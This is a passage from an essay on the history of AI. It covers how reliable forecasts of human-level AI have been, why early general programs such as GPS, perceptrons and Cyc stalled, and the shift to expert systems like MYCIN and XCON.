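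Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. The joke therefore fits about a third of the forecasts. The rest were widely scattered, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other forecasts.

They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, soon enough to save them from death. The law failed: of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes the edited collection, supports their finding. It reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the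 predicted wait.

The comparison of experts with non-experts, however, relied on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that described how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the date rested on an expert's intuition without further reasons. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert while Goertzel did not. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. The figures of 21 in 62 and 13 in 33 still show that people often choose dates about twenty years away, but they do not show that experts forecast like everyone else.

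When Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by occupation, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These percentages are based on small numbers of people. AGI researchers may expect early success because they know the work best, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected early success.

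The finding about failed forecasts has a subtler flaw. Armstrong and Sotala thought that if the failures looked like all the other forecasts, recent forecasts probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that thirty people made forecasts in 1980, another thirty in 1990 and another thirty in 2000. Each time, ten people said 10 years, ten said 20 and ten said 30. If no AI had arrived by the end of 2010, 60 of the 90 forecasts would have failed:

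| Forecast | Made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years ahead | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years ahead | 30 | 10 |

Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, compared with only a third of all forecasts. Short forecasts come due first, so they should be overrepresented among failures even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the failures instead have the same mix of lengths as the whole collection, early and later forecasters must have differed. It is more useful to compare early and later forecasts directly. AI Impacts found that all six public forecasts from before 1980 in the edited collection predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Forecasts from before and after 2000 looked similar.

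Muehlhauser mainly objects to the sample. Of the 65 forecasts in the edited collection, 46 (about 70%) came from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close circle of futurists that formed on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, whose contractors assembled the collection, had close links with the futurists and with the website that published most of the interviews. People with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts, so the patterns in this collection may not hold for AI researchers in general.

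### Effort and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" from "insight" to explain why dates for AI are so hard to predict when engineers forecast other things quite well. Grind is work that enough effort and money will finish, and people estimate it reasonably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is grind on a worldwide scale, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly smooth trend.

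Insight means an idea that nobody has had yet, and no amount of effort guarantees it by a given date. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In 2012 a forecaster could say little more than that it had gone unproved for a century and a half and so probably wouldn't be proved soon. It was proved in November 2026, using AI. The hypothesis was an easier case than human-level AI in one respect, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody in 1960 could have listed the ideas that human-level AI would require.

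Forecasters who rely on computing power, such as Moravec, treat AI as a matter of sustained effort alone. Armstrong and Sotala object that a forecaster has to show that no new insight is needed, and that many don't. McCarthy thought the problem needed both insight and effort. In 1977 he asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and estimated that it would take five to 500 years. That range is useless for planning, but it reflects how little anyone knew.

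A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), adds that the distinction between grind and insight is one of degree. A problem can also change from one kind to the other. Neural networks needed new ideas before they worked well, but much of the later progress came from making them larger and training them on more data. A forecaster in 2026 therefore has a better case for treating the remaining work as grind than Good had in 1962, though researchers disagree about how much insight is still missing.

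### Does past failure predict future failure?

Seventy years of failed forecasts of human-level AI don't show that current forecasts are wrong, though people often argue that they do. Any forecast that comes due before human-level AI first arrives will fail, so we would see a long run of failures whether the arrival was a century away or a week away.

Chess shows that a long record of failure can be a poor guide to the future. By early 1997 the forecast of a computer champion was thirty years overdue, yet Kasparov lost to Deep Blue that May. The strength of the programs was a better guide. *ComputerChess History*, written before the match, acknowledges that the early forecasters had badly underestimated the problem, but predicts from the state of the hardware and software that Kasparov's defeat was inevitable and perhaps a few years off.

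Seventy years without success is still some evidence that the task is difficult. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how much. It assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, and that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After n years of failure, the probability of success within the next m years is then m/(n + m + 1). If we count from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and assume that nobody has succeeded yet, n is 70. The probability of success within twenty years is therefore 20/91, or about 22%, which is low but not negligible. The rule doesn't account for how capable the machines have become, so good evidence about that should count for much more.

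The failures are more damaging to the methods behind the forecasts. Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for an answer, with little chance to learn from mistakes. Credentials don't make up for this lack of feedback. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop said that ten men could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Its four organisers were Shannon, McCarthy, Minsky and the designer of an IBM computer. Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible observer in 1955 would have trusted the organisers, who were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, did much better in 1965 when he predicted that the optimism would fade.

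A predicted date based on an expert's intuition therefore deserves little more trust in 2026 than it did in 1957. A forecast based on measured progress avoids Simon's mistake, but it is open to other objections, such as whether the trend will continue and whether it measures the right thing.

The record also doesn't show whether today's forecasts will prove too early or too late. The founders of the field were too optimistic, but the dates predicted in most of the later forecasts in the collection had not yet arrived when Armstrong and Sotala studied them. They concluded that people should attach much more uncertainty to any date for human-level AI. Adding uncertainty to a forecast of 2045 makes both 2028 and 2080 more plausible.

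## Why did early programs fail to become general?

The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s could point to working programs. By 1960 computers could prove theorems in logic, play legal chess, translate a few dozen Russian sentences and sort simple patterns. Each program handled a small version of its problem, and many researchers expected to solve the full-sized version by continuing in the same way. They got stuck for several reasons, some mathematical and others related to how much people know without ever putting it into words.

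### The General Problem Solver

In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they built with the programmer J. C. Shaw and meant to be general from the start. GPS separated its method from the facts about any particular problem, so in principle the same method would work for logic, algebra or a puzzle.

The method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that removes it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had tried GPS on eleven kinds of task, one of them a puzzle about a monkey. The monkey stands by the door of a room, a box stands by the window, and bananas hang out of reach in the middle. The solution runs roughly like this:

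1. The monkey has no bananas. "Grab" would fix that, but it requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box.
2. The box is in the wrong place. "Push" would fix that, but it requires the monkey to be beside the box.
3. The monkey is in the wrong place. "Walk" fixes that and is possible at once, so the monkey walks to the window.
4. "Push" is now possible, and the monkey pushes the box to the middle.
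5. The monkey is still on the floor. It climbs the box and grabs the bananas.

To get this far, the program needs a table like the one below.

| Difference | Action that removes it | What the action requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey has no bananas | Grab | Box under bananas, monkey on box |
| Box in the wrong place | Push | Monkey on the floor beside the box |
| Monkey in the wrong place | Walk | Monkey on the floor |
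| Monkey too low | Climb | Monkey beside the box |

The programmer wrote every row of the table that GPS used to match differences to actions, and ranked the differences by difficulty so that the program would move the box before the monkey climbed it. The puzzle is hard for a real ape because the ape has to notice that a box is something to stand on. A person had already noticed this before GPS started work. The method was general, but someone had to break down each new problem before the program could work on it.

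Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a critique written for the RAND Corporation, found the same thing in the work on logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved their program by letting it plan with only the most important rules, but they chose those rules themselves, sorting twelve into eight "essential" and four "inessential". Dreyfus argued that a program could not make such a choice without a second program to identify what mattered, which would itself need another. He also pointed to an experiment in which Newell and Simon compared GPS with a person solving a problem aloud. The person went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no mechanism for doing.

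### The combinatorial explosion

Even when a programmer has described a problem perfectly, the program may have too many possibilities to examine. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn. Looking two moves ahead, one by each side, gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play. Looking ten moves ahead gives 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 million billion. A computer that examined a billion lines a second would need 32 days to examine them all, and looking one move further would take three years. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further in the same time.

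AI researchers knew this early. In his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky estimated that a full search of draughts would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and one of chess about 10¹²⁰. Even a parallel computer made from all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in a reasonable time, so he concluded that better hardware alone would not be enough.

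The programs therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that cut the search down. Some of these cuts are safe. Once a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can ignore the opponent's other replies. At best, this reduces the ten-move search to about 105 million lines, but the number still multiplies as the search deepens. Other cuts are risky. Most queen sacrifices are blunders, so a program that never considers them saves a lot of time but misses some brilliant wins. Newell once suggested considering them occasionally, at random. Dreyfus replied that a good player considers them when the position calls for it, and nobody knew how to write that as a rule.

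In the early 1970s theorists showed that the trouble went well beyond games. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* recounts how researchers found that key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were "NP-complete (or worse)". A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In school timetabling, for example, anyone can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once, but a timetable that depends on forty yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible versions, and each extra choice doubles the number. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but most computer scientists believe that none exists.

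This ended the hope that a single technique could solve every problem efficiently. It left open whether machines could match people, because people can't solve the worst cases either. Schools settle for a timetable that is good enough, and modern programs solve many large practical cases exactly. The early programs lacked a good way to tell which few possibilities were worth examining.

### What one layer of a network cannot do

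Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, hoped that a machine could acquire such a sense by learning. His perceptron was a neural network whose connections changed in response to its mistakes. Its basic unit resembles the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, except that each input has an adjustable strength, or weight. With two inputs, A and B, the unit fires if w₁A + w₂B is greater than a threshold, θ.

This unit cannot do some simple tasks. One is computing "exclusive or", which is true when one input or the other is on, but not both. To compute it, the unit would have to meet four conditions that cannot all hold at once.

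| A | B | Required result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | silent | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | fires | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | fires | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | silent | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The top row requires θ to be non-negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training will find them.

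A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit computes "A or B", another computes "A and B", and a third fires when the "or" unit fires and the "and" unit does not.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert analysed a larger machine, in which many detectors with fixed wiring took input from a grid of points and only the final unit learned. They proved that the machine could determine whether the number of lit points was odd only if at least one detector was connected to every point on the grid, so it could not build its answer from small local observations. This task, called parity, is the same as exclusive or when there are two points. The machine had similar trouble determining whether a figure was all in one piece.

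The proofs are correct, but they don't apply to networks with several trained layers. On those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called it an important research problem to find out whether that judgment was right, but few people tried. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus write that almost everyone in AI took the question as settled, and that by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on networks. They add that the mathematical part of Minsky and Papert's book ignored Rosenblatt's chapters on machines with more layers.

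The brothers were not neutral, since Hubert had been quarrelling with Minsky and Papert for twenty years. Perceptrons had also disappointed people before the book came out. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with them, and that the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones. The same was true of the symbolic programs that Minsky and Papert preferred. Researchers still needed faster computers and a practical way to train the inner layers of neural networks.

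### Translation and the box in the pen

Machine translation had the clearest early success. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Anthony Oettinger at Harvard built an automatic Russian dictionary the same year. According to Dreyfus, five American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next decade.

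Translation programs could look words up, but choosing between a word's meanings could require knowledge of the world. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation himself, showed this in 1960 with a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "the box was in the pen." A reader sees at once that this pen is a child's playpen. Grammar doesn't help, because "the ink was in the pen" has the same structure, and neither does any simple rule about the neighbouring words. The reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and knows that a thing has to be smaller than whatever contains it. To translate "pen" into a language with different words for the two, a program would need those facts too, along with countless others for other sentences. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of supplying a machine with a universal encyclopedia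 too fanciful to discuss.

In 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which were paying for the research, asked a committee to assess it. John Pierce, the Bell Labs sceptic who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, chaired the committee, and Oettinger was a member. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. People had to correct the output before it was much use. The committee also found no shortage of human translators and saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. It recommended spending on basic research in linguistics and on aids for translators, such as automatic dictionaries. Communications of the ACM calls the report "damning" and says that American funding for the field dried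 up afterwards.

ALPAC was judging value for money as well as science, and it never claimed that good machine translation was impossible. Bar-Hillel's argument was more fundamental, but he assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia. Language models now handle his sentence easily because they learned enough about the sizes of boxes and pens from their training text, without anyone giving them a list.

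### Writing common sense down

In the 1970s researchers began to call this the common-sense problem. People know that water makes things wet, that a dropped cup falls and that a person's head goes with them when they leave a room. They seldom say these things because everyone else knows them too.

Some researchers tried to get round the problem by keeping the program's world very small. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, obeyed typed commands about coloured blocks on a table and answered questions about them well. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" more realistic and join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that this could not work, because the world of business or the theatre makes sense only to someone who already understands what people want and why, and so cannot be treated as a separate set of facts. Winograd came to share their doubts and later taught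 the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main influences, to computer science students at Stanford.

Minsky proposed "frames" in the early 1970s. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. The program assumes the usual details, like a cake and presents from the guests, unless it is given different ones. This saves the programmer from stating every fact about every party, but the program still has to determine which frame applies and when an unusual detail matters. According to the brothers, Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough.

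Douglas Lenat set out to write the facts down anyway. In 1984 he started Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", at a research consortium in Texas. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language based on logic, so that the program could draw conclusions from it. From the fact that a person has died, for example, Cyc could infer that the person will not buy groceries next week. Each context had its own set of facts, so Dracula could be a vampire in fiction even though vampires don't exist.

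In a much-repeated story, Cyc was processing an account of a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. The program had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single object, "FredWhileShaving", which did contain some. It therefore generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Cyc's developers could easily add a fact to deal with Fred, but they could not list in advance all the facts that other stories would need.

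Lenat expected Cyc to know enough after about ten years to learn mostly by reading, but it never reached that point. By the time he died in 2023, it held tens of millions of statements and rules, and companies had used it for particular jobs, such as searching medical records. Cyc was a serious test of the idea that common sense is a very long list of such statements and rules, and nearly forty years of work did not produce a general intelligence. A longer list might have succeeded, but writing it was a very slow way to obtain knowledge that language models later got, less reliably, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

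### Moravec's paradox

Researchers had also misjudged which tasks were hard. Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox, although others had noticed it too.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so good that we don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly, so it feels difficult. A computer has no such history, and may need only a few thousand simple steps to prove a theorem in logic but a vast amount of arithmetic to find the edge of a cup in a picture, as Moravec's estimate for the retina showed.

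The paradox has since weakened for perception and movement. Programs now recognise faces, speech and everyday objects well, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and legged robots run over rough ground. The paradox still largely holds for manual skills in 2026. AI programs can do advanced mathematics, but no robot can be trusted to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a ten-year-old. Robots fold laundry and load dishwashers in demonstrations, and some work in warehouses and factories arranged to suit them. They are much less dependable with soft, slippery or half-hidden objects they have not handled before.

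The supply of examples explains this pattern better than evolution does, since sight is as ancient as grasping and machines mastered it much sooner. The internet holds billions of pictures and an enormous amount of text, but no comparable record of what people feel in their fingers when they pick up a wet glass. A robot can collect that experience only in real time, breaking some glasses in the process, or in a simulation that gets the physics of touch slightly wrong. If this is right, the remaining gap depends on data and engineering, and it could close faster than we would expect if it came from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

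### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus thought in 1965 that all these difficulties had a common cause. Researchers assumed that thinking consists of many small, definite operations on definite pieces of information. He held that people often do something else, and he described three abilities that he believed no digital computer could have:

- *fringe consciousness*: being vaguely aware of many things at once, so that one of them stands out when it matters
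- *telling the essential from the accidental*: seeing what a problem turns on before trying to solve it
- *tolerance of ambiguity*: making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires

Dreyfus's best evidence came from a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through the possible moves. Dreyfus called these two activities "zeroing in" and "counting out". Simon believed that the noticing was also a search, but a fast and unconscious one. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player didn't let the unconscious search run until it found the best move, instead of switching to a slow and clumsy conscious one.

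He used betting on horses to extend the argument to everyday life. A program could bet quite well using each horse's age, jockey and past results. But now and then a race depends on something odd, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss what a sensible person would catch.

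Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | His verdict in 1965 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Done |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, basic logic | Programmable | Done |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent | Machines beat the best players and prove major theorems |
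| Informal activity | Ordinary language, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Machines do much of it well |

He argued that success in the easy areas was no reason to expect success in the others. By the usual measure of progress, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be on his way to the moon. Bar-Hillel called this error the "first-step fallacy." People take a first success as evidence that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal, but that follows only if no different kind of obstacle lies in between.

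Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave the angriest reply. He accused Dreyfus of seeing one method fail and concluding that every method must. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. He added that how thinking feels from the inside is little evidence of how a brain works and no evidence of how a machine has to work. Papert also recounted that a newer chess program, written at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus by 1967, after Dreyfus had emphasized a ten-year-old novice's 1960 win over Newell, Shaw and Simon's program.

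Papert made several valid points against Dreyfus, but he called him incompetent so often that Dreyfus's central objection, that nobody can break everyday life down into separate facts, got lost. Newell later admitted that the field had "simply not engaged" with it. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus's work could have improved AI if it had been less hostile to the people in the field.

Neural networks have since settled much of the dispute, though neither side was entirely right. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not capture ordinary language or the recognition of varied patterns, and that skilled players do more than search. In AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 go program, a neural network takes in the whole board and suggests a few promising moves, which a search then examines. This is close to zeroing in and then counting out. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college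 in Indiana, compare the network's learned patterns to fringe consciousness.

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by counting out, examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a method that experts had helped to tune. The neural networks that process language run on digital computers, using the definite operations that he thought could not even approximate human judgement. In his defence, Dreyfus, following Shannon, left room for a new type of computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities. A neural network is arguably such a computer, but it runs as a program on the old type. Papert's question about size was therefore a good one, although the approach that used the extra capacity was the one that he and Minsky had called sterile.

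The fallacy applies to neural networks as much as to GPS. Dreyfus and Dreyfus made this point in 1988, when networks were becoming popular again. They thought a network might only be able to generalise as people do if it had human needs and emotions, and a body that could be hurt. Language models have no such body, yet they handle a great deal of everyday context. This may be because they learned from text written by people with bodies. That would also help explain why they handle a description of a kitchen so much better than robots handle a real one.

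## Why did researchers turn to narrow, practical systems?

Between about 1970 and 2010, most AI researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs for particular jobs. Nilsson, who described this shift towards "performance programs" in 1995, had made it himself. He had helped to build the robot Shakey, which combined sight, planning and movement, and by the late 1970s he was working on a program that advised geologists about where to find ore. People have attributed the shift to pressure from sponsors, the usefulness of narrow programs, the ease of measuring progress on them and embarrassment over the early promises. Each explanation fits some years and some laboratories better than others.

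### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Researchers began turning to narrow systems before sponsors demanded it. In the mid-1960s Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who had moved to Stanford, began work on DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL proposed structures for a chemical compound from its formula and from the output of a mass spectrometer, a machine that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. The program worked well because it used a great deal of knowledge about chemistry to rule out most of the possible structures.

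Specialist knowledge offered a way around the combinatorial explosion that had defeated the general programs, because it cuts a search down to a manageable size. But a program that relies on it will be narrow, since knowledge of chemistry doesn't help with a sick patient. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, reports that insiders agree that the crucial intellectual change of the late 1960s and 1970s was the shift from looking for more powerful methods of reasoning to looking for better ways to store knowledge. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of the field's first twenty years.

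### Sponsors who wanted results

The best-known setback for general AI in Britain was a 1973 report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. According to Haigh's earlier column in Communications of the ACM, the Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill approved of specialised work on industrial automation and on computer models that helped scientists study the brain, but he opposed funding ambitious attempts to unite the two in a new, general science of machine intelligence.

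McCarthy debated the report with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. Menzies (2003) recounts in *21st-Century AI* that McCarthy objected that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and nobody thought that was a reason to stop. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Lighthill's colleagues kept studying it and made considerable progress. McCarthy regretted that the BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

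The report ended government support for AI at nearly all British universities, according to Menzies. Whether it had any effect abroad is much less clear. Even in Britain, funding returned within ten years, when a committee under John Alvey recommended a £350 million programme for computing. One of its four areas was "intelligent knowledge based systems", which mostly meant expert systems.

American AI research depended on ARPA, the defence research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research money to serve a military purpose, and in 1973 it applied a stricter rule to ARPA, by then renamed DARPA. The 1969 rule changed the paperwork more than the research. Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office until 1973, did not think it had made him drop any projects. He and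 his staff could always find a military use to describe to Congress.

New managers at DARPA made more difference than the law did. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the agency's directors in the 1970s began to ask for milestones and charts, as if for an engineering project. This suited basic research badly because nobody can predict when a discovery will come. George Heilmeier, who had led the team that invented the first liquid crystal display, became director in 1975. DARPA had by then spent more than $50 million on basic AI research, and he wanted to know what national defence had gained from it. He suggested that AI researchers get computers to read Morse code through noise, pick key words out of speech and help with sonar.

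Heilmeier refused to renew a programme on understanding speech because he thought it was still basic research, and Nilsson concedes that Heilmeier was probably right. Work on English-language questions survived because it could help commanders search databases of ships, and computer vision survived because it could help analysts with aerial photographs. Nilsson's group at SRI, a research institute in California, lost its funding for a program that would guide an inexperienced mechanic through a repair. He then joined the work on PROSPECTOR, the program for geologists, which the US Geological Survey was funding.

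Funding changed what some leading researchers worked on, and its effects can be traced project by project. But it affected a few laboratories most, and their members later wrote most of the memoirs. Many histories describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter. Haigh checked this against the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

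These figures measure interest rather than grants or jobs, since joining a society is easy, but they do rule out the idea that researchers left AI in large numbers. The newcomers may also help explain the turn to narrow systems. Many were researchers and developers in other fields who thought AI might help with their own work, and a chemist or engineer with that aim usually wants a program for chemistry or engineering.

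### A diagnosis worked by hand

MYCIN, the medical program, is an example of what such people could now build. Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford medical student, developed it in the early 1970s with Bruce Buchanan and Stanley Cohen. The National Institutes of Health funded it, so DARPA's new rules were not the reason it was narrow. Each rule in MYCIN had a "certainty factor", a number for how strongly an expert believed the rule's conclusion. Under Rule 36, if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.6, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*.

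MYCIN usually worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. In the example below, the rule about oxygen is made up to keep the chain short.

1. The program's goal is to identify the organism. Rule 36 could show that it is *Bacteroides*, so the program checks the rule's three conditions.
2. No rule supplies the dye result or the shape, so the program asks the doctor. The doctor is sure that the organism is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, which gives each condition a certainty of 1.
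3. Another rule concludes that an organism is anaerobic, with a certainty of 0.8, if it grew only in the airless culture bottle. The program asks about the bottles, and the doctor confirms it.
4. The three conditions together are only as certain as the weakest of them, which is 0.8. Multiplying by the certainty of Rule 36 gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The program now has moderate evidence for *Bacteroides* and then tests other possibilities. If the doctor asks the reason for the question about the bottles, the program can print the rule it is trying to apply. In one evaluation, most of the expert judges found 70% of MYCIN's recommended treatments acceptable. Stanford faculty generally scored below 75% by the same criteria.

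The certainty factors caused trouble as the number of rules grew. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so two rules at 0.6 gave 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is reasonable if the rules rest on separate evidence, but if both depend on the same symptom, the program counts that symptom twice and the combined certainty is far too high. Such overlaps were more common in larger programs, and developers often had to adjust the numbers on old rules when they added new ones. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which avoid the problem by recording which facts depend on which.

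MYCIN was also brittle, meaning it failed badly in situations its makers had not prepared it for. McCarthy is said to have told it about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. The program accepted this because it was built to deal with infections, and nobody had given it the rule that men don't get pregnant.

The method could also be used outside medicine. Shortliffe's colleague William van Melle removed the medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, which he called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Other people then added rules about tax planning or structural mechanics. As with GPS, a person still had to supply everything EMYCIN needed for each new subject, but now companies would pay for the work.

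### What XCON saved and what it cost

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, checked computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX machines in thousands of combinations, and a typical one had about 90 components. If an order left out a cable or a cabinet, the customer could not use the computer and did not pay until the part arrived. DEC had failed three times to automate the checking with ordinary programming. In 1978 it began a fourth attempt with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1, added any missing parts to each order and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together.

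Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that by 1986 XCON configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. It did so more consistently than DEC's human editors, who were glad to leave the routine orders to it. By 1989 DEC put the net return from XCON and its related programs at more than $40 million a year.

The program had nearly been abandoned three times during development. The word "expert" led managers to expect expert performance from the start, but the prototype made mistakes, as new employees do. Turning it into the finished product took more than 50 person-years, and the number of rules rose from about 750 to 3,500. About half of the added rules corrected or refined what the program already did, and the rest covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as planning where the cabinets would stand on the floor. Such work never ends because a computer company keeps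 designing new machines.

By 1989 the family of programs had about 17,500 rules, and DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain them. Even at $200,000 a year each, a generous guess, the staff would have cost less than $12 million a year, which was a bargain for DEC. Few other companies had a problem as large, costly and well defined. A firm that hoped to save $1 million a year could not afford dozens of specialists to keep its rules up to date, especially when a shortage had driven up their wages.

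### The boom and the collapse

Many companies tried expert systems anyway. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in them at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. One list from the 1980s describes more than 130 systems in use. They helped farmers decide when to sell grain, accountants apply new tax laws and builders choose foundation piles. The credit company Dun & Bradstreet had one with about 800 rules, and the company's analysts agreed with 98.5% of the system's decisions.

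Governments joined in because of Japan. In 1982 its trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The budget was about ¥54 billion, or $380 million. Feigenbaum told Americans that unless they spent heavily on expert systems, Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its aims, and Britain and the European Community set up their own programmes.

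Funding for AI was still plentiful when the 1984 panel warned of an AI winter. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case that he considered unlikely, in which the vehicles failed to roll, the Japanese project failed, every start-up company collapsed and nobody could get a grant for anything connected with AI. In this scenario, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

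Much of it came true within about five years. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987, and its budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. The Japanese project built a machine with 512 processors, but ordinary commercial workstations soon outperformed it, and its software had no notable uses. Cheaper workstations also destroyed the market for the specialized computers that American firms had sold for AI programs.

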